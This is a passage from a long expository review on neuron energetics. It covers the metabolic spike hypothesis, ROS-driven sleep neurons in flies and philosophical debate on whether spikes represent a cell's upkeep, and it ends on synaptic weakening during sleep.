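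Styr and colleagues favour a version of the energy explanation. They suggest that a lower set point may be an adaptation to reduced spare capacity, and that it saves energy and helps keep the tissue alive. The steady ATP level is compatible with this, because a neuron could keep its ATP constant by firing less before its supply ran short.

Their other measurements fit the energy-saving explanation less well. Neurons that fire half as often to save energy should use less oxygen to make ATP, but the amount they used for this did not fall after two days of teriflunomide. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured oxygen use and firing in separate cultures, and the neurons in the oxygen experiments may not have been firing at their usual rates.

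The NMDA receptor results favour the calcium explanation. According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU researchers identify key role of NMDA receptors in brain function*, activity at these receptors lets calcium switch on the signalling pathway that changes the set point. Both of the laboratory's ways of moving the set point therefore involve calcium, but only DHODH has an obvious link to metabolism.

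The two explanations are hard to separate because calcium also helps control energy production. In *Frequency- and spike-timing-dependent mitochondrial Ca2+ signaling regulates the metabolic rate*, Stoler, Stavsky and colleagues link the calcium that enters mitochondria during spiking to the metabolic rate of cortical neurons. The same signal could indicate both how much a cell has fired and how much energy it needs to produce. *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* proposes that metabolism might also cause some spikes directly.

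For now, the calcium explanation needs fewer assumptions. Teriflunomide changed both calcium uptake and spare capacity, so we can't tell from its effect which change moved the set point. A better experiment would raise spare capacity while keeping calcium uptake constant. If the set point depends on spare capacity, it should rise, and the neurons should return to the higher firing rate after later disturbances.

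## Do neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves?

If mitochondria influence how much a neuron fires on average, they might also cause some of its spikes directly. Many neurons fire without any input that would explain it, in sleeping and waking animals, in brain slices and in culture. This is puzzling, because every spike uses energy and these spikes seem to carry no message. To explain them, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* (2023) that a neuron with too little input fires metabolic spikes, which use up surplus energy and so protect it from toxic by-products of respiration.

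In this hypothesis, a neuron uses firing to regulate the level of reactive oxygen species (ROS) in the cell, whereas in homeostatic plasticity firing is itself what the neuron regulates.

### How a quiet neuron could harm itself

Mitochondria take electrons from fuel and pass them along the respiratory chain to oxygen. This releases energy, which pumps protons across the inner mitochondrial membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme, ATP synthase, which uses the flow to turn ADP into ATP. When the neuron uses ATP, for example to pump out sodium, the ATP becomes ADP again and returns to the mitochondria.

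If a neuron's input falls, it uses less ATP and so produces less ADP. ATP synthase slows down for lack of ADP, and protons build up on one side of the mitochondrial membrane, which makes it hard for the electron transport chain to pump more across. Electrons then back up in the chain, and some escape and react with oxygen to form reactive oxygen species (ROS). A spike relieves the blockage because pumping out the sodium that entered turns ATP into ADP, which lets the electrons move again.

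ROS also rise when energy demand is very high, because more electrons pass along the chain and more of them escape. A plot of ROS against energy use is therefore V-shaped. The evidence for this curve comes from heart mitochondria and from other cells outside the brain.

Muscle cells can avoid the low-demand side of the V by taking in less glucose or storing the surplus as glycogen or fat. Chintaluri and Vogels argue that neurons are worse at both. Their central assumption is that ATP synthase is the slowest step in a neuron's energy production, so that a full proton gradient is always available for a sudden burst of input. Handling input may take up to 80 per cent of a neuron's ATP, so a quiet period would remove most of the demand at once.

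Neurons may have more control over their fuel than the hypothesis assumes. *Fueling thought* (Yellen, 2018) reviews evidence that neurons can themselves break down more glucose when stimulated. In one experiment with cultured neurons, moderate stimulation more than doubled their use of glucose, while their use of lactate, another fuel, declined. But the hypothesis depends on how quickly neurons can cut their fuel supply when input stops, and experiments with stimulated neurons don't measure that.

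### A rule with two thresholds

A neuron could not regulate itself by measuring ROS alone. A high level might mean that it should spend energy or that it should save it. Chintaluri and Vogels therefore combine ROS with ATP in a single metabolic signal:

metabolic signal = ROS × (ATP − optimal ATP)

The optimal ATP level is the one at which ROS are lowest. The signal is positive when the neuron has a surplus of ATP and negative when it has a shortage. If the signal is above an upper threshold, the model neuron fires metabolic spikes. If the signal is below a lower threshold, the neuron cannot fire even when it receives input. Between the two thresholds, it responds to input normally.

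In the table, the optimal ATP level is 10, the thresholds are +4 and −4, and ROS equal 1 plus the distance of ATP from its optimum. (These numbers are for illustration.)

| Situation | ATP | ROS | Metabolic signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little input | 12 | 3 | +6 | Metabolic spike |
| After the spike | 11 | 2 | +2 | Fires only if input arrives |
| Intense input | 8 | 3 | −6 | No spikes, even with input |
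| After a pause | 9 | 2 | −2 | Responds to input again |

The spike in this example uses 1 unit of ATP. If it used only 0.4 units, ATP would fall to 11.6 and the signal to 4.16, which is still above the threshold. The neuron would fire again, lowering the signal to 2.64, and then stop. Neurons therefore fire in bursts when each spike uses little ATP and fire single spikes when each uses more. By varying the energy used by each spike and by everything else in the neuron, Chintaluri and Vogels produced silence, regular firing, bursts and continuous firing from the same rule.

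This is a form of on-off control, and it can work within milliseconds. Unlike synaptic scaling, it needs no lasting change in the cell.

### From one mitochondrion to a network

The rule comes from the second of four models. The first describes a mitochondrion in which ROS approach a level that depends on ATP and on the proton gradient, ΔΨ:

ROS = [ATP × ΔΨ / a + (1 − ATP) × (1 − ΔΨ) / b]³

The constants a and b determine how much each side of the V contributes. If a and b are both 1, and ATP and the gradient each range from 0 to 1, ROS settle at 0.55 when ATP and the gradient are both 0.9 or both 0.1, and at 0.125 when they are both 0.5. A spike briefly lowers ATP, so it reduces ROS in a neuron with surplus ATP and increases them in a neuron that is short of it. The V is built into the equation, so the model can show what would follow from such a curve but not that neurons have one.

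The third model reproduces recordings from a fly neuron whose firing changes with ROS. It has a potassium channel that stays open longer when ROS are high. More potassium current usually makes a neuron harder to excite, but here it brings the voltage down faster after each spike, so the neuron can fire again sooner.

The fourth is a network of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, each receiving input from a random 2 per cent of the others. Each neuron also has a current that depends on its metabolic signal and makes the neuron easier to excite when it has surplus energy. While outside input drove the network, its neurons fired at high rates and ran short of energy, so this current made them harder to excite. When the researchers switched the input off, activity collapsed. Energy use fell, the metabolic signal rose, and a few neurons fired and set off the rest.

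Activity then continued indefinitely without outside input, in avalanches whose durations followed a power law. Chintaluri and Vogels point out that this resembles recordings from real brain tissue. The resemblance is weak evidence for metabolic spikes. The metabolic signal rises across the whole network when activity stops, so it acts as a slowly varying shared input, and such an input can produce these avalanches on its own.

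### The fly's sleep neurons

Kempf, Song and colleagues provided the experimental basis for the third model in *A Potassium Channel β Subunit Couples Mitochondrial Electron Transport to Sleep* (2019). They studied about two dozen neurons that put fruit flies to sleep. In these neurons, the potassium channel Shaker is attached to a protein called Hyperkinetic, its beta subunit, which holds a molecule of NADPH. When ROS are high, the NADPH loses electrons and becomes NADP⁺. The channel then takes longer to shut off during a change in voltage, and the neuron fires faster.

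Several experiments support this sequence. A night without sleep increased ROS production in the mitochondria of the sleep neurons. Kenyon cells, which are active while a fly is awake, showed little sign of this even after 24 hours. When the researchers gave the sleep neurons an enzyme that safely diverts surplus electrons to oxygen, the flies slept almost seven hours less per day. In other flies, the sleep neurons carried a protein that produces a reactive form of oxygen under blue light. Nine minutes of light made these neurons fire faster and sent more of the flies to sleep. Flies whose sleep neurons lacked Hyperkinetic did not respond this way.

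Rorsman, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep pressure accumulates in a voltage-gated lipid peroxidation memory*, later reported that ROS damage fats in the cell's membranes, and breakdown products of these fats oxidise the NADPH. The ROS themselves probably don't reach the channel. When the researchers held a neuron at −80 millivolts after exposing it to light, the change in the channel lasted at least 20 minutes. A rise in voltage lets the channel release the NADP⁺ and take up fresh NADPH, so firing gradually reverses the change.

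These neurons are good evidence that mitochondrial by-products can alter firing, but they don't follow the rule in the table. According to Kempf and colleagues, a second potassium channel, Sandman, keeps them mostly silent while the fly is awake, which is when ROS build up. They fire only after some other signal removes Sandman from the membrane, and the state of Hyperkinetic then determines how fast. If the neurons fired to protect themselves, they should fire when ROS are high, but they stay mostly silent for hours while ROS accumulate.

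It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends beyond flies. Mammalian neurons have related channels and beta subunits, but *Diversification of Potassium Currents in Excitable Cells via Kvβ Proteins* (2022) notes that nobody had yet tested whether the natural currents through these channels in neurons respond to rapid changes of this kind.

### Regulating ATP instead

*The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, in which Rodrigo Vergara and colleagues (2019) set out a broader theory, makes ATP itself the regulated variable. If A is the amount of ATP available, P its production and C its consumption, then

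dA/dt = P − C

When A is above its usual level, the neuron produces less ATP, uses more, or both. When A is too low, the neuron does the opposite.

Suppose a neuron makes and uses 100 units of ATP a minute, and a loss of input reduces its use to 70. It could steady its ATP by cutting production to 70 or by using 30 more units. Vergara's theory allows either. Metabolic spikes are necessary only if the neuron can't reduce its fuel supply quickly enough, so Chintaluri and Vogels's theory depends much more on that assumption than Vergara's does.

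Vergara and colleagues also apply their principle to synaptic scaling. They propose overexciting cultured neurons with bicuculline for 48 hours while partly blocking ATP production. If energy drives the scaling, the neurons should reduce their energy use faster than usual, and ATP should return to its normal level sooner. This result would be hard to interpret, because a shortage of ATP can reduce firing without any change in synapses.

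Much of that direct effect comes from ATP-sensitive potassium channels, which open when ATP runs low. Vergara and colleagues cite an experiment in which diazoxide, a drug that opens these channels, reduced both bursts and regular firing in young neurons from the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus.

When ATP runs low, ATP-sensitive potassium channels open and make a neuron less likely to fire, which is a well-established way for neurons to save energy. Chintaluri and Vogels suggest that closing these channels could also help start metabolic spikes, which neurons fire to use up surplus ATP. But if ATP already keeps most of the channels closed, a surplus can't close many more, so other channels would probably have to provide most of the depolarization that triggers these spikes.

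High ATP causes spikes in the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas. When blood sugar rises, these cells make more ATP, which closes their ATP-sensitive channels and makes them fire. The firing serves to release insulin, not to use up the ATP. So even if a surplus of ATP were shown to make a neuron fire, the firing might not serve to reduce the surplus.

### Predictions and tests

Chintaluri and Vogels acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had observed low energy use raising ROS in neurons. Kempf's results fit such a rise, but her group inferred the low energy use from the neurons' silence. The sleep neurons now provide better evidence. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) found that ATP in these neurons was about 1.2 times higher after a night without sleep, and that activating the neurons during that night protected their mitochondria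 from breaking up.

Evidence for the other side of the V is easier to find. *Activity-dependent mitochondrial ROS signaling regulates recruitment of glutamate receptors to synapses* (2024) reports that the longer researchers stimulated a particular worm neuron, the more ROS its mitochondria produced. Showing the whole curve would require measuring ROS in the same neuron at low, normal and high energy use.

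The most direct prediction concerns Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire rapidly without input. Silencing one with a steady current should raise its ATP and ROS and make it die sooner. No one appears to have published this experiment.

Experiments that silence neurons with tetrodotoxin come close to testing this idea, and they offer little support for it. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* cites a study in which ATP at the synaptic terminals of cultured hippocampal neurons stayed constant when the drug stopped their spikes. Neurons in scaling experiments also survive two days of silence. Neither result is decisive. ADP can fall sharply while ATP barely changes. If a cell has 100 units of ATP and 10 of ADP, turning 5 units of ADP into ATP raises ATP by only 5 per cent but halves the ADP. Chintaluri and Vogels also warn that tetrodotoxin may react with ROS.

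They also predict that in neurons with plenty of ATP, reducing the number of electrons stuck in the respiratory chain will reduce spontaneous firing, and increasing the number will increase it.

| Intervention | Stalled electrons | Predicted firing |
|---|---|---|
| Block lactate dehydrogenase, which helps turn lactate into usable fuel | Fewer | Falls |
| Block DHODH or other enzymes that feed extra electrons into the chain | Fewer | Falls |
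| Block the exchange of ATP for ADP across the mitochondrial membrane | More | Rises |
| Limit oxygen while keeping sodium levels steady | More | Rises |
| Block the mitochondrial calcium uniporter | More | Rises |

The lower firing rate of neurons with blocked DHODH fits the second row, but that result was already known. Later results conflict with the last row. *Neuronal Mitochondrial Calcium Uniporter (MCU) Deficiency Is Neuroprotective in Hyperexcitability* (2024) describes neurons without the uniporter that had less spontaneous excitation and lower ROS, but their proton gradient was weaker, and the hypothesis predicts a stronger one. Permanently deleting a gene is different from briefly blocking a channel in a cell with ample ATP, so the prediction could still hold under the proposed conditions.

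Another experiment challenges the idea that spikes reliably use up a surplus. Vishwanath, Comyn and colleagues (2026), in *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species*, reduced Letm1, a protein that removes calcium from mitochondria, in cultured rat neurons. Calcium then stayed in the mitochondria longer after each burst of activity and kept ATP production high. ATP at synapses averaged 2.64 millimolar, compared with 1.32 in normal neurons. Several days of tetrodotoxin removed the difference, so in these cells firing had created the surplus.

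Spikes therefore increase both the use and the production of ATP, and their net effect depends on how long calcium stays in the mitochondria. Normal neurons kept their ATP steady during a minute of stimulation at 10 Hz. The surplus was not obviously harmful either. The altered synapses still released transmitter normally, and flies and mice with less Letm1 in memory circuits formed long-term memories after training that was too brief for normal animals. Vogels and Chintaluri were among the researchers, but the experiment did not test metabolic spikes.

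Evidence from the retina gives the idea more support. *Energetic diversity in retinal ganglion cells is modulated by neuronal activity* (2025) measured ATP in individual cells of living animals. The most active type had the lowest ATP, and low ATP was associated with better survival after damage to the axon. Harm from surplus ATP could explain this, but so could many other differences between the cell types.

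Chintaluri and Vogels (2024) applied their model to Parkinson's disease in *Loss of metabolic spike regulation may lead to disease onset*. In their simulations, dopamine neurons that lose their metabolic spikes release too little dopamine. The researchers propose that the cells then make more dopamine, and that clearing a harmful by-product eventually kills them. But too much activity may also harm dopamine neurons. *dVGLUT Is a Mediator of Sex Differences in Dopamine Neuron Mitochondrial Function* (2025) describes how a rise in membrane potential adds to ROS by making the respiratory chain work harder. Extra firing would help these neurons only on the low-demand side of the V.

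### A costly valve

A neuron firing at 4 Hz spends about 22 per cent of its energy budget on spikes and about half on synaptic input. If it loses all its input and falls silent, its energy use drops by 72 per cent. Each 1 Hz of firing restores about 5.5 per cent of the original budget, so the neuron would have to fire at about 13 Hz, more than three times its original rate, to make up the whole loss.

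A neuron's own firing may not need to make up the whole shortfall in energy use, because in a network each spike also makes other neurons spend energy on their synapses. This is how a few spikes could revive the whole simulated network. But these spikes also send signals to cells that may be using their own firing to represent something. Chintaluri and Vogels reply that a network with balanced excitation and inhibition can cancel out stray spikes.

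Cells can also protect themselves without firing. They can neutralise ROS with protective enzymes, or let protons leak back across the mitochondrial membrane without making ATP. Sarnataro's flies slept less when they had extra proteins that allow this leak, as the hypothesis that surplus electrons cause sleep would predict. Chintaluri and Vogels argue that spikes act faster than most alternatives and can keep working for as long as the surplus lasts. Their case would be stronger with evidence that the other methods are not enough in a normal neuron.

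Spontaneous firing also has well-understood causes. Some neurons have ion channels that bring the membrane potential back to threshold after every spike, which is why isolated crustacean neurons and dopamine neurons in slices can fire without input. The hypothesis is compatible with this because it concerns why neurons have these channels and what adjusts them. But neurons may have them for other reasons. For example, a dopamine neuron with a steady background rate can signal an unexpectedly bad outcome by firing less, which a silent neuron could not do. Chintaluri and Vogels accept that the same spike may both carry a signal and protect the neuron, so firing without input is not enough to show that a neuron fires to protect itself.

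## Are neural signals partly about the cell's own upkeep?

If a neuron sometimes fires because it has energy to spare, its signals may be partly about its own upkeep, depending on whether "about" refers to a spike's cause, its function or what it represents.

### Cause, function and representation

The causal claim, which is the weakest, is that a neuron's firing depends partly on its metabolic state. An experimenter can test it by changing the cell's metabolism, keeping its input the same and checking whether its firing changes. The claim is true of at least some neurons, since low ATP opens potassium channels that make them fire less. But this dependence isn't enough to make every spike about metabolism, since firing also depends on temperature and nobody thinks that every spike is about temperature.

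The functional claim is that neurons fire partly because firing keeps them healthy. Most philosophers in this debate take a trait's function to be whatever past examples of it did that led to its selection. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but the sound is only a side effect. Using up surplus ATP could likewise be a side effect of firing. If silenced Purkinje cells died early, that would show firing benefits them, but researchers would also need evidence that this benefit explains why the cells fire without input.

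Selection usually means natural selection among animals, in which case keeping a neuron healthy matters only because it helps the animal. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued for a broader notion that includes cases where some things survive and others are lost, even if none reproduce. If silent neurons died while those that used up their surplus energy by firing survived, firing could acquire, within one animal's lifetime, the function of maintaining the cell.

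A spike represents the cell's state only if a receiver responds to the spike and that response succeeds because the spike matches the state.

### How a signal can be wrong

A simple theory of representation, which holds that a signal represents whatever causes it, cannot explain how a signal could ever be wrong. For example, a frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark, moving object. If a drifting speck of dirt triggers the frog's visual signal, the theory counts dirt as part of what the signal represents, and so implies that the frog has made no mistake.

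Teleosemantics is a family of theories meant to solve this problem by explaining representation through functions. Fred Dretske proposed that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. He discussed ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets that guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. Dretske recognised that the function of the internal magnets doesn't by itself settle whether they have then misrepresented where the safe sediment is or correctly indicated the local magnetic field.

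Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal. The frog's signal represents food because snapping at an object helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food. A beaver's tail splash represents danger to other beavers even if many splashes are false alarms.

The sender-receiver model describes how such arrangements arise. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) traces the model to the philosopher David Lewis, whose example was Paul Revere's lantern code during the American Revolution. A man in a church tower could see how the British were coming and hung one lantern for land or two for sea. Revere could act, but he could see only the lanterns. Both men gained if Revere's action suited the route the British took, so neither had a reason to change his half of the code.

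Lewis assumed that both parties understood the situation. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or simple trial and error can establish the same kind of code. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that the consequences of each action reshape the rules for sending and responding. The sender and receiver can therefore be very simple, but the consequences must depend on whether the response fits the state of the world.

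### Is a neuron a good receiver?

The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2012 that single neurons are at best weak receivers of meaning. In her account, a receiver must be able to gain something from its environment by responding to a signal, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. When one domino knocks over another, the push is not a message, because the second domino gains nothing by falling and cannot respond in any other way.

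A neuron is a somewhat better candidate than a domino for a user of information. But if an animal mistakes a predator for a rock, the neurons in its visual cortex get no immediate penalty for their part in the error. The animal itself gains or loses by its response, and it can respond in many ways. Cao therefore regards the whole organism as the real user of information about the world.

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, quote Cao's conclusion that a neuron's message would be something like "I'm active! I'm active!" Cao compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any of the symbols. Hutto and Myin go further and deny that any brain activity has content. They think brain activity varies with conditions in the world and guides behaviour without representing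 anything. If they are right, spikes can't represent the cell's upkeep or anything else, such as a face or a sound.

Cao's argument is less damaging to the idea that neural signals are partly about the cell's upkeep than to the idea that a neuron represents the outside world, because the message she imagines is about the cell's own activity. Homeostatic plasticity also gives neurons some of the flexibility she requires. After two days without input, a neuron responds more strongly to the same packet of transmitter. The neuron may benefit from this if it works better or lives longer when its activity stays in range.

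In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Romain Brette argued that descriptions of spikes as a code are often misleading. Cao and Rathkopf (2019) replied in *Modest and immodest neural codes*, allowing that neurons may learn "modest" codes of their own but expecting these codes to explain only a modest amount. Homeostatic plasticity supports a very modest code, because the neuron responds to hours of activity and a single spike hardly affects the average.

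### What can the next neuron learn from a third spike?

If a neuron fires twice in response to an input and once more because it has surplus ATP, the next neuron receives three similar spikes.

Suppose also that weak and strong inputs are equally common, and that a weak input normally causes two spikes and a strong one three. In a fifth of the weak cases, surplus ATP adds a third spike. Out of 100 inputs, 50 strong ones and 10 weak ones then produce three spikes. If the next neuron responds to three spikes as a sign of strong input, its response is right in 50 of those 60 cases, or 83 per cent. Without the extra spikes it would always be right, so they are noise for the purpose of detecting strong inputs.

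The same spikes carry some information about the sender's energy. Surplus ATP causes a spike in 10 of the 100 cases, and all 10 are among the 60 cases with three spikes, so three spikes raise the probability that the sender had a surplus from 10 to 17 per cent. In Claude Shannon's theory, a signal carries information about something if it changes the probability of that thing. A scientist recording from the neuron could use this information. But for the spike to be a message about energy, the next neuron would have to respond in a way that succeeds because the sender has a surplus.

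The simulated network in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* comes close to this. A few metabolic spikes set off activity that returns to the neurons that fired them and uses up their surplus, so the response helps the sender. But the receiving neurons respond to every spike in the same way, and the simulated firing rates and intervals between spikes were much the same whether outside input or metabolism drove the activity. The extra spike therefore triggers useful activity without being a message about energy.

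A distinctive pattern of metabolic spikes could become a message if receiving neurons came to respond to it differently. An experimenter could test for this by producing the pattern in a neuron with no energy surplus. If the pattern is a message, the receivers should respond as usual, but mistakenly, like a beaver that dives in response to a false alarm.

The same spike can also serve both signaling and metabolism, so it may not be possible to single out one of the three spikes in the example as the metabolic one. If surplus energy makes a neuron more excitable, an input that would have caused two spikes may cause three, and all three depend on both the input and the surplus. Chintaluri and Vogels point out that an auditory neuron can fire hundreds of times a second in silence and still signal a sound by firing faster. If the background rate is steady, the next neuron can respond to the increase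 alone, and the background spikes carry no message and add little noise.

The receiver does not have to be another neuron. *Signaling in the Brain* asks whether synapses or glia fit the sender-receiver model better than whole neurons do. Glia are a promising candidate because they help supply neurons with fuel. If an astrocyte delivered more fuel whenever a nearby neuron fired heavily, its response would succeed because the neuron needed the energy. But a metabolic spike would then bring more fuel to a neuron that already had too much.

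### Hungry mice and a signal about fat

Experiments on underfed mice provide a clearer example of a signal about energy, although the signal comes from fat cells and concerns the whole animal. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues fed adult male mice less over two to three weeks, until the mice were at 85 per cent of their original weight. They then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films or moving stripes.

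Excitatory currents were 29 per cent smaller than in well-fed mice, and so was the estimated ATP needed to pump out the sodium they carried in. Imaging of ATP confirmed that the cortex was using less energy. Each open AMPA receptor channel let through less current, but the neurons had not removed these receptors from their synapses, which they would do in downward scaling.

The neurons still fired at their normal rate. Their membranes had a higher resistance, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting potential was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the spike threshold. These changes also amplified random fluctuations in voltage. Suppose stripes at the wrong angle for a neuron bring its voltage, on average, halfway from the resting potential to the threshold. If the typical fluctuation is a quarter of the distance between the two, the voltage is above the threshold about 2 per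 cent of the time. If the fluctuation grows to a third of that distance, the figure rises to about 7 per cent, so the neuron responds more often to the wrong angle.

In the underfed mice, neurons responded to a 32 per cent wider range of angles. The researchers could still tell from the neurons' activity whether a mouse was watching an outdoor scene or its home cage, but had more trouble telling similar scenes apart. The mice had the same difficulty. In a water maze where they had to swim toward one of two striped patterns, they matched well-fed mice when the stripes' angles differed by 10 degrees, but did worse when the angles differed by 7.5.

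A fuel shortage in the neurons is an unlikely explanation. The mice ate until they were full before the recordings, which brought their blood glucose to normal levels, but their neurons' responses stayed imprecise. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat, remained low. When Padamsey and colleagues gave underfed mice leptin for ten days, enough to restore normal levels, the neurons' precision recovered.

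Leptin fits the sender-receiver model well. Fat cells send it, its level tracks the body's energy reserves, and the brain responds by saving energy when they are low. The response can also be mistaken, because injected leptin restored precise, energy-intensive vision in animals whose food was still scarce. Planer and Godfrey-Smith note that hormones resemble signals between animals more closely than patterns of neural activity do.

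The spikes in these mice were about upkeep only in the causal sense that their pattern depended on the animal's energy reserves. Other neurons still used them for vision. The regulation also served the whole animal's energy budget, since a neuron responding only to its own fuel supply would not be expected to change when leptin did. It is still unclear whether leptin acts on the cortex directly or through other brain regions or hormones.

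The effect may be limited to males. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* reports no significant change in energy use or visual precision in underfed female mice. Their leptin did not fall significantly either, which fits the hormone's proposed role.

### Every cell maintains itself

The calcium inside a neuron, which guides the production of ion channels, is the best candidate for a signal about the cell's own state. This signal can be wrong. In one of O'Leary's simulations, a neuron that lost a channel restored its calcium level by falling silent.

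Dretske's problem with the bacteria applies here too. The calcium level either misrepresented the neuron's firing or correctly indicated calcium, which might be all the cell regulates. Millikan's approach favours the first answer if cells evolved this response because it kept their firing useful. Even so, calcium would represent the cell's activity to other parts of the same cell, which is no reason to think that the spikes a neuron sends to its neighbours are about its upkeep.

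Brette gives a broader reason to take upkeep seriously. In Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette*, an interview about his book *The Brain, in Theory*, he describes neurons as "living units" rather than components, and cognition as the collective behaviour of autonomous cells. Unlike a component, which has only the function its designer gives it, a neuron has to stay alive while it takes part in the brain's work. Researchers who ignore this could mistake a cell's response to its own needs for a message about the world.

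However, all living cells maintain themselves. Liver and skin cells also make ATP and control their internal chemistry, and electrons leak from the respiratory chain in every cell that has one. Signalling isn't special to neurons either. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) includes bacteria among its examples, since they release chemicals that let them respond to how many neighbours they have.

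Neurons would not necessarily be unusual even if their spikes both maintained the cell and carried a signal. The insulin-producing cells of the pancreas also fire when their ATP is high, and other tissues respond to the insulin by taking up sugar from the blood. This is a better example of a spike that signals an energy surplus than any metabolic spike yet proposed, although the surplus is in the blood and the cell is not a neuron.

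A defender of Brette's view can reply that upkeep could matter for minds without being unique to neurons, because it could be necessary but not sufficient. Whether it gives a cell goals of its own is a separate question. But since liver cells maintain themselves too, upkeep can't explain why brains have minds and livers apparently don't. The explanation must be something else about neurons, most plausibly how they are connected and what the animal does with their signals.

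## What does sleep do to synapses and firing rates, and how does that bear on consciousness?

People woken from deep sleep often report no experience at all. During deep sleep in rodents, many cortical synapses seem to shrink, and neurons that have been firing too fast return to their usual rates. Homeostatic plasticity might therefore help explain why experience fades, although the two could also share a cause or merely coincide.

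Mammals alternate between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when vivid dreams are most common, and non-REM sleep. In deep non-REM sleep, neurons across the cortex fire together for a few hundred milliseconds (ON periods) and then fall silent together (OFF periods). Electrodes on the scalp pick up this alternation as slow waves. The strength of these waves, called slow-wave activity, rises with time awake and declines during sleep. Deep non-REM sleep dominates the early part of a human night and REM sleep dominates the end, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*.

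### The price of plasticity

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis (SHY) in 2003. The review *From macro to micro* reduces it to four claims, which in plain terms are:

- Being awake strengthens synapses in the cortex overall.
- This strengthening raises slow-wave activity in the sleep that follows.
- Slow-wave activity brings about a general weakening of synapses.
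- The weakening accounts for benefits of sleep, particularly for memory.

In *Time to Be SHY?* (2012), Tononi and Cirelli call sleep "the price we pay for plasticity" and argue that the brain uses it to weaken synapses. Awake animals learn mainly by strengthening synapses, but strong synapses use more energy and leave less room for further learning. If the brain weakened synapses during the day, when its activity depends on what the animal is doing, a mouse that spent the day in one corner of its cage might lose what it knew about the rest. Spontaneous activity during sleep can draw on memories more evenly.

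In this account, stronger synapses produce larger slow waves because they make neurons switch between firing and silence more nearly in unison, and the waves in turn weaken the synapses. The critique *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* notes that the hypothesis links learning in waking to high levels of noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes arousal. Noradrenaline is low in non-REM sleep, so firing that would strengthen a synapse during waking might weaken it during sleep.

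The process would slow as synaptic strength approached its baseline. Suppose a day awake raises average strength from 100 to 120 units, and each hour of slow-wave sleep removes a quarter of the excess. Strength falls to 115, 111, 108 and 106 over four hours, and slow-wave activity declines with it. Proportional control is enough here because the day's learning has stopped by the time the correction begins.

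Slow waves seem to depend on how much a brain region has been used. According to *Sleep smart*, extended learning increases slow-wave activity locally in later sleep, and immobilising a person's arm reduces it. Still, Tononi and Cirelli stress that SHY concerns a function of sleep rather than a specific mechanism. SHY could still be right if something other than slow waves weakens synapses, but not if synapses are generally as strong at the end of a night's sleep as at the start.

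### Smaller synapses after sleep

de Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues (2017), in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle*, measured 6,920 synapses from the motor and sensory cortex of 12 mice. Four mice had slept for most of the previous seven hours, four had been awake of their own accord at night, and the researchers had kept four awake during the day by giving them new objects. Using electron microscopy, the team measured the area of contact between each axon and spine, which increases with synaptic strength.

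The contact area was 18.9 per cent smaller after sleep than after spontaneous waking, and 17.5 per cent smaller than after enforced waking. The two waking groups hardly differed, so neither time of day nor the stress of staying awake explains the result.

Most synapses were smaller after sleep by about the same proportion, but the largest fifth were not significantly smaller. For example, if synapses of 10, 20 and 40 units become 8, 16 and 40, the neuron's total input falls, but the largest synapse supplies a greater share of it. However, each mouse was measured only once, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to any individual synapse.

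Diering, Nirujogi and colleagues (2017), in *Homer1a drives homeostatic scaling-down of excitatory synapses during sleep*, measured AMPA receptor components in mouse forebrains collected four hours into the dark phase, when mice are mostly awake, or four hours into the light phase, when they mostly sleep. Synapses contained less of two components, GluA1 and GluA2, in the sleep phase, but the total amount in the forebrain did not differ between phases.

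The team also followed 383 spines in the motor cortex of living mice. GluA1 fell in 58 per cent of them during the sleep phase and rose in 42 per cent. Spines that had more GluA1 than average in the waking phase lost the most, which seems to conflict with de Vivo's finding that sleep spares the largest synapses. Part of this loss may be a statistical effect, because spines chosen for a high reading tend to have a lower one next time. But the same effect should have raised the low readings, which stayed the same on average, so some of the decline was probably real.

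The decline depends on Homer1a, the protein that cultured neurons need for downward scaling. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Deprivation Handicaps Brain's Ability to Form New Memories* reports that synapses of sleeping mice contained 250 per cent more of it than those of waking mice. In mice without Homer1a, AMPA receptor levels did not fall in the sleep phase. Neurons make the protein in response to activity during waking, but noradrenaline keeps it out of the synapses. Adenosine, which builds up during waking and causes sleepiness, helps it enter them.

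One of Diering's results fits SHY poorly. When the researchers kept mice awake for the first four hours of the light phase, Homer1a still entered the synapses, and AMPA receptor levels matched those in mice that had slept. The mechanism that weakens synapses can apparently become active in a tired animal that is still awake.

Liu, Niethard and colleagues (2024), in *Slow-wave sleep drives sleep-dependent renormalization of synaptic AMPA receptor levels*, had a different result in rats. GluA1 in the neocortex was about 37 per cent higher after six hours without sleep than after undisturbed sleep. Preventing only REM sleep made no difference, so non-REM sleep was probably responsible for the lower level. But they did not find the link between GluA1 levels and slow-wave activity that would be expected if slow waves weaken synapses. They had recordings from only 18 sleeping rats across two experiments,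 so they could have missed a modest link.

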